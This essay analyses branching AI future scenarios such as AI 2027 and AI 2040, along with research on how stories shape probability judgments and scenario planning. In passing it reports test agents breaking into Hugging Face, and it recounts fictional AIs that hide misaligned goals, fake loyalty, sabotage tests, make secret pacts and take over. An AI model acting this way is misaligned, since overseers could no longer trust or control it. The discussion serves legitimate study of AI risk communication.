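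Slowing down could still be a good idea. With the invented numbers, it fails about three times out of four but is far better than racing.

#### Two endings hide all the others

The introduction to *AI 2027* describes the story as "one of many possible futures", and the group explored many other branches while writing it, but most readers will see only its two endings. Neither ending shows AI progress stalling, or an aligned AI helping a few people set up an open dictatorship, although the slowdown ending discusses the second possibility at some length.

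In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, including one in which AI's abilities plateau. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which lists the main uncertainties and combines their possible values into different futures. Five scenarios cover far more possibilities than two endings can. But a reader who assigns probabilities by counting endings will now give each one 20% instead of 50%, with no better justification. The five scenarios also don't branch from a shared past, so they show less about the effect of any one decision.

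#### Equal space suggests equal odds

*AI 2027* has its readers choose an ending by clicking one of two adjacent buttons, which is likely to make them give the endings equal weight or assume that choosing the good one is most of what it takes to bring it about.

The natural reply is that the group labeled everything, including its own optimism. In a footnote, *AI 2027* also rejects mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says its authors hope their story won't come true. It would be unfair to call the group dishonest after this many warnings.

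But readers can tell from the labels only which way to correct, not how far. "Optimistic" could describe an ending with a 40% chance or a 2% chance. Readers might also forget the boxes by the time they click on an ending, though experiments could test this better than argument can. The group has a reasonable excuse for leaving the numbers out, since a precise percentage would make its guesses about superhuman AIs look more scientific than they are. A wide range would avoid this problem, and the group gave one for Plan A a year later.

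### The pauses of 2026

Real companies have now faced a question somewhat like the one before the Oversight Committee. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement on its own, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests. In *AI 2027*, the company's own safety team raises the warning, so the real events reflect less well on the developer.

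By the end of that month, people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter supporting a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

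In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slow down. Fortune reports that the companies therefore want the government to back common rules and verify that everyone is following them at the same time. If four companies each decided independently, with a 0.3 probability of slowing down, the chance that all four would do so is below 1%. If they would all follow a verified agreement, P(slow) is the probability of getting that agreement. In *AI 2027*, one company has a clear lead and the President shuts down its American rivals soon after the vote, so the committee hardly has to consider them.

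OpenAI then slowed down on its own anyway. In August it said it had reduced the pace of development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to AInauten's *OpenAI announces slowing pace of development after hack by rogue agent*. AInauten welcomed the move but noted that it came only after an agent had broken into another company. The companies' several pauses in 2026 were all partial and reversible.

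The signatories were therefore a little too pessimistic. A company in a close race can slow down alone, at least partly and for a while, but it is much less clear whether it could do so for four months, as OpenBrain does.

The pauses also fit neither ending of *AI 2027* very well. OpenAI's August pause falls somewhere between the compromise that OpenBrain's CEO proposes before the vote and a real slowdown, and the story has no branch for it. The story includes later decisions, such as the President's refusal of a Chinese treaty, but the reader chooses a branch only once.

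People who dislike the single vote could say that the real pattern is safer because companies have an accident, stop, fix the problem and carry on. Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this to Kokotajlo in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, using Hugging Face as her example. He answered that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a smart AI with bad goals might conceal them until it no longer needs to. He also expects developers to have to stop and start over several times on the way to superintelligence, with delays that add up to far more than three months.

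His answer is a good reason not to rely on accidents. It is a weaker defense of the single vote, because he expects a careful developer to need a series of stops. A more realistic version of the fork would make P(good) depend on the total length of the delay. Two weeks would presumably change it very little, but a decade might change it a lot.

### A test for an honest fork

A fork misleads when readers draw a conclusion from it that its author wouldn't defend. These questions cover the main ways in which that can happen:

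- Does the author say which branch is likelier, and roughly by how much?
- Do the branches have similar luck, apart from what the choice itself brings about?
- Does the author say what else has to go right after the good choice?
- Does the author mention important outcomes that neither branch shows?
- Could the people in the story really make this choice, and would making it once be enough?

*Manna* does badly, partly because it has no branch point. Brain gives no odds, his Australia has other advantages besides common ownership, and nobody in his America can choose the better society. The story can support a claim about how people might live if they owned the robots together, but not the choice he offers on his contents page. This probably does little harm, since few readers would mistake a short novel for a forecast.

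*AI 2027* does better because it identifies one branch as more plausible, admits that the other is optimistic, and mentions that many more were explored. It doesn't say how much less likely the hopeful branch is, and it leaves the warning that Agent-4 might never get caught to a footnote. The single committee vote is the least realistic part. Two easy changes would fix most of this. *AI 2027* could give a rough probability range beside each button, and it could add a short third ending in which the committee votes to slow down but the researchers fail to find a method in time.

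*AI 2040* gives the clearest odds, because its authors have estimated how likely something like Plan A is, and Kokotajlo has estimated the risk of catastrophe if it happens. It also sketches four other plans, and Kokotajlo describes Plan A as years of constant contact between officials, which is closer to how governments really make decisions. Its weakness is that it relies on luck, since America keeps making good decisions for more than a decade and the story never shows a mediocre government trying the same plan.

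To know how much Plan A would improve the odds, a reader also needs the chance of a good outcome without it. Kokotajlo came close to giving that number when he told Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. Compared with a 15% risk of catastrophe under Plan A, that suggests an improvement of at least 35 percentage points, if he meant roughly the same outcome in both estimates.

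## What readers take from one story, two or several

People can know that a scenario is only one possible future and still come away expecting it to happen. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this by having people read about, imagine or explain a hypothetical event and then asking how likely it is. None of these experiments tested *Manna* or *AI 2027*. Most used a sentence or a short writing task, and many had students as participants. They give a fair idea of whether a story raises or lowers people's estimates, but a poor idea of how much a 24,000-word story would change them.

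### One detailed story

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Any such California flood is also a North American flood, so it can't be more likely. But the students gave the earthquake flood 3.1% on average and the flood with no stated cause 2.2%.

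Professionals made the same mistake. The two psychologists repeated the experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

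Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A break in relations would have been fairly likely if Russia had invaded Poland, and that higher probability raises people's estimate for the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to have both had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%.

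*AI 2027* has many links of this kind. OpenBrain lets its models stop reasoning in English because neuralese carries more information, and it keeps using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind. Each link makes the next event easier to believe, but it also adds one more thing that has to happen.

The shorter description doesn't always get the better estimate, though. The students who judged the plain flood may not have thought of earthquakes, which would have made their estimate too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Someone who gave an AI takeover almost no chance because he couldn't see how it would happen can reasonably raise his estimate after reading *AI 2027*. But he would be wrong to think that the takeover it describes is likelier than an AI takeover of any kind.

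They also warn that scenarios make plans look more likely to succeed than they are. A plan succeeds through one sequence of fairly likely steps but can fail in many individually unlikely ways, so success makes the better story even when failure is just as probable. This should make readers too optimistic about the slowdown ending and Plan A, since in both a plan works. It might also make them too pessimistic about the race ending, in which Agent-4's plan works.

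Asking for a count instead of a percentage helps. In another version of the heart attack problem, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the researchers asked a new group how many men out of 100 fit each description, only 25% made the same mistake. Scenario authors could likewise ask readers to picture 100 committees that vote to slow down and estimate how many of them get the good ending.

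Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without explaining how it would happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students were asked before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the victory, which made no difference. Carroll's interpretation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

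His second experiment had less clear results. He had 93 students imagine a good or a bad season for the defending college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but they didn't predict a better record. Perhaps imagining a good season made a memorable event like a bowl game easier to picture without changing what the students thought about the other games.

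Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease can make people think they are more likely to catch it if it is easy to picture, and less likely if it is hard to picture. So if readers find a good future hard to picture, a hopeful ending that gives them little to work with may leave them more pessimistic than before.

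### A second story

A second story can undo the effect of the first. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman gave 307 Indiana students the records of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, along with each firefighter's answers to a test of how much risk they liked to take. The answers contained no pattern. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. On a scale from 1 (a strong negative relationship) to 13 (a strong positive one), the first group's own estimates averaged 10.1, the second group's 5.9, and those of students who explained nothing 8.2.

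Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. All of these groups averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, about the same as the students who explained nothing, and it didn't matter which explanation came first. They weren't just averaging the two explanations, because students who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship gave about the same estimates as those who explained a positive relationship and then none. Students who explained two relationships were also as confident as everybody else. When they gave reasons for their estimates, they often brought up relationships that they hadn't been asked to explain.

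The second experiment, with 548 students in Wisconsin, was about an upcoming football game between two fictional high schools, Norwood and Medway. Explaining a big win for one team made that win seem likelier, as expected, but explaining a big win and then a narrow win for the same team removed the effect. These students still recalled a larger share of facts favoring that team than students who explained nothing. Judging *AI 2027* by what people recall of it could therefore be misleading, because a reader may remember the biological weapons and the drones better than anything in the slowdown ending and still have a balanced view of the odds.

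Hirt and Markman's third experiment is the most relevant to paired endings. In the early summer of 1993 they paid 115 baseball fans to read scouting reports on the seven teams in the National League East and estimate the chance that the Montreal Expos would win the division. Most of the fans first had to explain how the Expos might have won, and some of those then had to explain a win by another team. One of the seven teams, the Florida Marlins, was playing its first season, and new teams usually do very badly.

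| What the fans explained first | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

A second story worked only if it was believable. Fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, though they hadn't written about the Phillies. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. The second story seems to have reminded the fans how well the Phillies were doing, which they already knew.

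The fans who explained nothing weren't good forecasters, though. They gave the Expos a 46% chance in a division of seven teams, while ranking the Phillies slightly above them. A second story brought people back to the estimate they would have made without any story, and that estimate may have been poor.

These results support pairing the endings if readers find the slowdown ending believable, since it should then make them less sure of the race ending. For a reader who agrees with Harms that the slowdown ending depends on miracles, it may have as little effect as the Marlins did. The group's own warning that this ending is optimistic could weaken its effect in the same way. That isn't a reason to remove the warning, because a reader who has good reasons to think the hopeful ending unlikely should go on expecting the worse one.

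The football experiment also suggests that the second story doesn't have to be hopeful. A version in which the committee slows down and the researchers still fail might make readers question the race ending's details just as well as a hopeful one would, and more readers might believe it.

### If one story is more vivid

Hirt and Markman had people write both explanations under similar instructions, so their experiments can't show what happens when one story is much more vivid than the other. Carroll's result suggests that readers would lean toward the vivid one. The baseball result suggests that a plainer story can still make them reconsider, as long as they believe it. If both are true, a vivid dark branch and a thin but believable hopeful one would leave readers more pessimistic than two equally vivid branches would, but less pessimistic than the dark branch alone.

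There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply neatly to readers of scenarios. The students and fans wrote their own explanations, while readers of *AI 2027* follow somebody else's. The participants also gave their estimates in the same session, but a policymaker might use a scenario months after reading it. Fans who knew more about baseball were less affected by explaining an Expos win, but very few readers can know as much about superintelligence as a fan knows about baseball, so knowledge may protect them less.

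An experiment on *AI 2027* wouldn't be hard to run. One group could read only the race ending, a second could read both the race and slowdown endings in full, and a third could read the race ending and a one-page version of the slowdown ending. All three would then estimate the chance of an AI takeover, right after reading and again a month later. Estimates from a fourth group that read nothing would provide a baseline.

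The closest recent work on AI used news headlines instead of stories. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

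This finding answers the common complaint that works like *AI 2027* distract the public from current problems. It doesn't show how people would react to a pair of endings, because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not expectations about two possible outcomes. A headline also lacks the kind of causal chain that made the Poland invasion scenario so persuasive.

### Several stories

A group of scenarios might instead make people less sure of any estimate. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, a study of scenarios in corporate planning, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast figures that mattered to a business question of their choice, such as a profit margin, and give a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a student who had expected a margin between 8% and 10% might now say between 5% and 12%.

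Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group, so something other than the scenarios could have widened the ranges. They also describe a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek with the opposite result. Psychology students forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago fifty years ahead, and those who used one or more scenarios were more confident than those who used none. Schoemaker's MBA students knew more about their subject, which might explain the difference.

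Phadnis and his colleagues then tested scenarios on people who make such decisions for a living. In workshops for American transport agencies, executives, shippers and government planners judged which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. Each expert gave a view beforehand, then spent a morning working through one of three or four scenarios with a group. In the afternoon the groups compared their conclusions.

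The experts' overall confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, 46% of judgments were "highly certain" both before and after the workshop, and at an ocean port, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. But between 55% and 70% of individual judgments changed, either in the advice or in the confidence behind it. After working with a single scenario, experts moved toward the investments that were useful in it and away from those that weren't. After seeing several, they preferred investments that left more options open.

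This study had no control group either, because the agencies needed every participant's advice. Some of the change may have come from a day of talking with other experts. But the result about single scenarios is what one would expect from Carroll's experiment, and it is a practical problem for *AI 2027*. An official who reads only the race ending will probably favor whatever would have helped in that story, while one who reads several has a better chance of noticing which measures would help in most of them. Keeping AI reasoning readable, for example, would be useful whether or not anyone votes to slow down.

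### The last ending

Hirt and Markman found no effect of order in their first two experiments. In films, the order may matter more. In "Film Futures" (2002), the film scholar David Bordwell argued that when a movie shows several paths from the same starting point, the paths are not presented as equal, and the last one seems the least hypothetical.

In Tom Tykwer's *Run Lola Run* (1998), Lola has 20 minutes to find 100,000 marks and save her boyfriend. The film tells the story three times. Lola dies in the first version, her boyfriend dies in the second, and in the third they both live and she has the money. She seems to learn from the earlier versions. In the first, her boyfriend tells her how to release the safety catch on a gun, and in the second she does it without help. The third version feels like the result of the other two and comes last, so most viewers leave thinking that Lola succeeded.

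Bordwell was interpreting films and didn't measure what audiences believe. His claim is also about which version feels real within the story, while Hirt and Markman asked how likely real or realistic events were. Viewers could feel that Lola's third run is the true one without thinking that casinos are a good way to raise money.

*Manna* has a single storyline rather than alternative paths, but it ends hopefully. Readers last see Jacob happily making pots in his village, several chapters after the dormitories. If Bordwell is right, Australia will feel like where the story was heading all along, even though most Americans in the plot are still in the dormitories.

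*AI 2027* lets readers click on an ending, so the order is largely up to them. Somebody who reads the race ending first and the slowdown ending second will finish on a hopeful note, while somebody who reads them in the opposite order will finish with human extinction. But some readers will read only one ending and miss whatever benefit the second would bring.

### Fear, and a way out

Authors also write paired endings to get people to act. Fear of a bad outcome can motivate people, but a frightening story might also make them give up. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a frightening message responded more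 strongly than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

The messages worked better when they included what psychologists call an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends and that doing it will help. This finding supports adding a hopeful branch less strongly than it seems to, because an efficacy statement is usually about something the reader can do, such as getting vaccinated. The slowdown ending shows a possible way out, but in it a ten-person committee makes the good decision, and hardly any reader will ever sit on such a committee.

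*AI 2040* comes closer, because Alexander wants voters to ask politicians whether their proposals are at least as good as Plan A. Any voter can do that, although it is hard to believe one voter's question will change much. Tannenbaum and her colleagues also found that frightening messages work better for things people do once than for things they have to keep doing, and political pressure mostly has to be kept up.

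A good future may also motivate people directly. Sherman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. But the homeowners were picturing their own living rooms, and they could get the product by saying yes. The parts of a hopeful branch that best motivate readers are probably the ordinary ones, such as what a person does all day in Brain's Australia, rather than the settlement of the solar system.

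Combining a story with numbers might avoid some of the problems. In *Pairing Facts with Imagined Consequences Improves Pandemic-Related Risk Perception* (2021), Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that people judged the risks of the pandemic better after an exercise that combined the two. One of the researchers, Samanez-Larkin, concluded in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* that "we need to better humanize data dashboards." Paired endings have the opposite problem, since they already have the human part but mostly lack the data. Researchers could count infections in a pandemic, but nobody can supply a comparably solid number for the chance that an alignment method works.

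### Why planners avoid a good-and-bad pair

Government agencies in the United States and France began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s. Other companies became interested after Shell responded well to the 1973 oil crisis. Planners use scenarios mainly to test decisions. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review in January 2026, explains that considering several very different futures lets leaders see how robust their strategy is. In the transport workshops, an investment counted as robust if experts found it useful in all or most of the scenarios and wasteful in none.

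Comparing a good future with a bad one doesn't help people much in deciding what to do, because everyone already prefers the good one. People are also tempted to plan for something in the middle, which may not be possible. And a pair puts all the good developments in one story and all the bad ones in the other, although real futures mix them. Writing three scenarios creates a similar problem. Peter Schwartz, who worked on scenarios at Shell and wrote a popular guide to the method, warned that clients tend to pick the middle one as the forecast.

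A common alternative is the scenario-axes technique, which Phadnis and his colleagues used for their transport scenarios. The planner combines two important uncertainties to get four futures. For AI, these could be whether alignment is easy or hard, and whether one company has a clear lead or several are close. If alignment is easy and one company leads, an AI takeover is unlikely, but a small group could end up with enormous power. If alignment is easy and several companies are close, power is spread more widely, but more people can misuse the technology. If alignment is hard and one company leads, a careful company has time to stop. The danger is greatest if alignment is hard and several companies are close. None of the four futures is simply good or bad, and a policy that looks sensible in one may be useless in another.

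The planners' advice only partly applies to *AI 2027*. A transport agency can't choose the price of oil, so its scenarios describe conditions it must adapt to. The branch point in *AI 2027* is a decision, and showing a good and a bad result is a natural way to explain why a decision matters. Figueres and Rivett-Carnac did the same with two versions of 2050. The advice still applies to everything after the vote that nobody decides, such as whether the alignment method works.

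### RCP8.5

Climate researchers have long argued about RCP8.5, an extreme scenario that many people read as a forecast. It is the highest of four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100, which researchers settled on around 2011 so that teams using different climate models could compare their results. Each pathway is named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100, in watts per square meter. RCP8.5 describes a world with heavy use of coal and no new climate policy. Its creators didn't say how likely it was.

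Many scientists and journalists went on to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", which most people would take to mean the future we get if nothing changes. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading. They argued that RCP8.5 would require about five times as much coal use by the end of the century, which was becoming less plausible every year. They wanted researchers to attach likelihoods to scenarios so that policymakers wouldn't mistake the worst case for the expected one.

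Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy disagreed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 figure, closer than to any other pathway, and argued that RCP8.5 was still useful for planning until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall well below RCP8.5 over the coming decades. Part of the disagreement is about dates, since a pathway can match the past fifteen years and still be a poor guide to 2100. Extreme cases are also scientifically useful because a strong push makes the climate's response easier to see in a model.

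The three milder pathways didn't prevent the misreading, and many of the people who misread RCP8.5 were experts. A second story may bring people's estimates back toward where they started, as it did for the baseball fans, but it doesn't show which story the author thinks is likely. Unless the author says, readers will infer it from a label or a title.

The comparison with *AI 2027* isn't exact. The AI Futures Project didn't mean the race ending as an extreme case, so readers who take it as close to a forecast aren't badly wrong about the authors' views. The year in the title is a closer parallel, because many readers took it as the date by which the authors expected AGI.

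## Whether the hopeful branch is the sketchier one

If readers lean toward the more vivid story, it matters whether hopeful branches are sketchier than dark ones. People often assume they are, but they may mean different things by "sketchy". A story can describe a good society in detail without explaining how it came about, or it can explain every step and stop on the day the good society begins.

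### Four measures

A branch can be sketchy in at least four ways:

1. The author spends few words on the path.
2. The author spends few words on the end state.
3. Few steps have both a date and a cause. A dated step is an event or period that the author places in time, and it counts as explained if the text gives some reason for the main change, even a weak one.
4. Dissent and setbacks get no answer. Somebody in the story objects, or a plan goes wrong, and the author never deals with it. An answer can be an argument, a later event, or an account of why the objectors lose.

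The first two measures are fairly mechanical. The other two need judgment, and another reader might get slightly different results.

*Manna* and the AI Futures Project's two scenarios are a very small sample, so it helps to add the five scenarios that Özcan and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings. The online version, *The future of AI*, sorts the scenarios by whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and by whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. The Centre says the team drafted them with its own staff and senior fellows and revised them in feedback sessions with outside experts. The team also talked informally to other scenario projects, including the one behind *AI 2027*.

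The Plateau scenario has a clearly better and a clearly worse ending. AI companies run short of good training data, and in 2027 the leading one, FrontierAI, bets on a last huge training run. In "A bright winter" the run disappoints and AI stocks crash, but cheap, modest AI tools spread and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds, a rival matches it and releases its own model openly, and hackers use altered versions to attack companies and governments. Nobody in the story chooses between these endings, which depend on whether the training run works.

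Other pairs are harder to classify. In one ending of the Big AI scenario, digital workers bring growth at the expense of labor and ethics, and in the other, a few companies are so powerful that even governments can't challenge them. The first is probably better, but few people would call it hopeful. The table therefore uses only the Plateau pair.

### The counts

On the *AI 2027* website, each ending's page repeats the shared story. Without it, the race ending is about 29,800 characters long and the slowdown ending about 52,000, including explanatory boxes but not footnotes. Dividing by six gives a rough word count. Everything from the start of 2029 counts as the end state.

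The Plateau endings are short enough to count word by word. Their end states are the passages that describe how people live after the crash or the crime wave. The unit is mostly the chapter for *Manna* and the page for *AI 2040*, so those rows allow only rough comparisons.

| Story | Path | End state | Dated steps explained | Dissent and setbacks answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manna*: America (dark) | roughly 3 chapters | roughly 1 chapter | 5 of 5 | Yes, resistance fails for stated reasons |
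| *Manna*: Australia (hopeful) | 230 words | most of 4 chapters | no dated steps | Questions yes, but nobody dissents |
| *AI 2027*: race (dark) | 4,100 words | 850 words | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown (hopeful) | 7,300 words | 1,400 words | 12 of 13 | Mostly |
| *AI 2040*: Plan A (hopeful) | most of 90 pages | epilogue and a supplement | nearly every year, but America's choice is stipulated | Cheating yes, politics less |
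| *AI 2040*: other plans | short sketches | ambiguous | few | Partly |
| Centre for Future Generations: A bright winter (hopeful) | 190 words | 190 words | 1 of 1 | Briefly |
| Centre for Future Generations: Decentralised mayhem (dark) | 630 words | 120 words | 3 of 4 | Mostly |

### The path

Of the three stories, *Manna* gives the least detail about how its hopeful future comes about. The founding of the Australia Project takes up about 6% of chapter 5, and Linda tells Jacob that he will learn the rest during orientation. Brain describes America's decline over about three chapters.

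In *AI 2027* the hopeful branch is about three quarters longer than the dark one, although its authors found it harder to write. The boxes make up roughly a quarter of each branch, so leaving them out would hardly change the comparison. But some of the extra length isn't about anything going well. One box of roughly 850 words is mostly about how somebody could use AI to seize power. Another has nearly 500 words on ways for America and China to verify a treaty, and the next paragraphs explain that they don't sign one. These passages are still useful because they show what people in the hopeful branch have to avoid.

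Plan A is by far the longest hopeful path, though Scott Alexander calls it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten. Even at 300 words a page, its 90 pages would hold 27,000 words, about three times the length of the whole slowdown branch, but some of those pages may cover the other plans. The AI Futures Project says in its announcement that it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

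*AI 2040* only sketches the alternatives to Plan A, so it has no dark branch of similar length. The race ending of *AI 2027* is a better comparison. The analysis *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes *AI 2040* as a "sequel-shaped counterproposal" to *AI 2027*. Plan A is also much longer than the race ending.

In the Plateau pair, by contrast, the hopeful ending is the sketchier one. "Decentralised mayhem" has more than three times as many words about how things happen as the hopeful "A bright winter". This is partly because the technology disappoints in the good ending, which leaves fewer events to report.

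### The end state

Brain gives more attention to the good end state than anyone else in the sample. Linda hands Jacob a printed catalog of more than 3,000 pages, with hundreds of pages of clothes and hundreds of meals. Cynthia wears something new every day and spends about 70 of her 1,000 weekly credits on it. These details make an ordinary week in Australia far easier to imagine than one in Plan A's 2040s.

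*AI 2027* is brief about the final years in both branches. From 2029 onward, the slowdown ending has about 1,400 words and the race ending about 850, a sixth of each branch. The slowdown ending's first paragraph on 2029 covers robots, fusion power, quantum computers, medical cures, safe cities, the end of poverty and Peter Thiel's flying car in about 40 words. The next paragraph is about inequality and mentions that Manhattan penthouses remain out of most people's reach.

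The hopeful branch of *AI 2027* is sketchy about its end state, but the race ending gives even less detail about its own. The race ending's 850 words also cover the treaty and the killing of nearly everyone, and only the last 170 or so describe the world that remains. A few details there are memorable, especially the bioengineered creatures that sit in offices approving of everything and are related to humans as corgis are to wolves.

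The main text of *AI 2040* describes its end state only briefly, because the group moved most of that material into the epilogue and a supplement. But it describes the 2030s at length, and the world is already far richer by then than it is now. Whether Plan A's end state is sketchy depends on whether the reader counts that decade as part of the good outcome or only as the path to it.

Half of "A bright winter" describes how people live. Doctors learn to check an AI's diagnoses, and scheduling assistants have safeguards against double-booking. These small details are easier to picture than a cured disease or a settled planet. "Decentralised mayhem" has a few sentences about companies paying for protection and governments teaching people to recognize scams, then describes the lasting condition of its world in one sentence about constant vigilance.

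### Dates and causes

Brain removed the years from *Manna*, but its American half still gives the timing of five steps, from the first installation of the software to the restaurant without staff. It also gives a reason for each step, usually money.

The Australian half gives no dates for Renson's work. Brain also doesn't say why Australia's government sold half the continent to a private corporation or why the rest of the country then decided to join, which are two of the most surprising steps. Even Cynthia calls the second "the amazing part".

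In *AI 2027*, the slowdown ending has 13 monthly headings between the vote and the end of 2028, and the race ending has three for the same period. The heading count overstates the difference because the race ending puts all of 2028 under one heading, although that year includes a public release, a secret pact between two AIs and an arms buildup, each with an explanation. Counting events instead would narrow the gap, but the slowdown ending would probably still have more.

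October 2028 is the only month in the slowdown ending without a real explanation. Many people have lost their jobs, but the AIs in government are managing the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". AI 2027 credits the AIs but never explains what they did. The race ending has the same sentence, with Agent-5 in place of Safer-4, so the scenario is vague about this kind of prosperity whether or not the AI is on people's side.

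In January 2028 the researchers find a training method that works, which counts as explained only under a generous rule. *AI 2027* describes how they search for the method and lists techniques they might combine, but it can't explain why the method succeeds, because nobody has such a method yet.

In the Plateau pair, the failure of the training run follows from the study's opening assumption that AI will hit a ceiling. The study gives no comparable explanation for the run's success, so the weakest step in this pair is in the dark branch.

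### Dissent and setbacks

The race ending handles dissent better than any other story here, because it has to explain why nobody stops Agent-5. The alignment team's urgent memos are lost among many others. By 2028, AI safety advocates have predicted so many disasters that didn't happen that people make jokes about them, and some suspicious people become less wary after long conversations with Agent-5. Each of these objectors is right, and the reader can see why each one loses. But Agent-5 suffers hardly any setbacks, which a skeptic could fairly call a gap in the dark branch.

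People in the slowdown ending have more to overcome. In June 2028 American diplomats offer Chinese diplomats a set of tests that would show whether DeepCent-2 is faking its loyalty. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress. A month later DeepCent-2 makes its secret offer to Safer-4. The offer avoids the problem of testing DeepCent-2's loyalty but doesn't solve it.

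Other objections in *AI 2027* get no answer. Members of the Oversight Committee ask whether the AI should serve all humans or only Americans, but mostly avoid the question because they have more pressing concerns. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AIs, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this. In its closing part about who rules the future, *AI 2027* does acknowledge that the candidate had a point. The researchers who worry that AIs wrote most of the safety tests for Safer-4 also get no reply, but they turn out to have been lucky.

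Jacob asks good questions about Australia, and Linda and Cynthia answer some of them well. When he asks what would stop him from demanding a 100,000-foot house on a thousand acres with a driveway of gold bricks, the weekly credits are a sensible answer. But none of the Australians he meets objects to the system itself. Linda explains that most crime is "a misunderstanding of the rules of society", so re-education is usually enough. Her theory doesn't account for somebody who understands the rules and thinks they are wrong. In the story of the founding, nothing goes wrong after Renson gives up his fight against Manna.

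Plan A explains in detail how to respond to a country that cheats, but has much less on politicians who don't want the deal. The reader of the announcement who doubted that politicians would adopt the AI safety community's worldview also wanted the plan's political assumptions at least listed. They also pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol outright, so a drastic, simple policy could easily win out over a careful one.

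"A bright winter" mentions several problems and usually resolves each in the same sentence or the next. Cybercrime has risen, for example, but large companies and essential services have strong defenses. "A bright winter" doesn't say what happens to small companies, which is an odd omission from the good ending because they are among the main victims in "Decentralised mayhem".

### What four pairs can show

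The hopeful path is shorter than the dark one in *Manna* and the Plateau scenario, and longer in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. We can't infer from a two-two split whether hopeful paths tend to be shorter. Even if the four works were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of hopeful paths that are shorter would run from about 7% to 93%.

The end states look more one-sided, with the hopeful one getting more space in all three pairs that allow a direct comparison. But this would happen about one time in eight even if each branch were equally likely to get more space.

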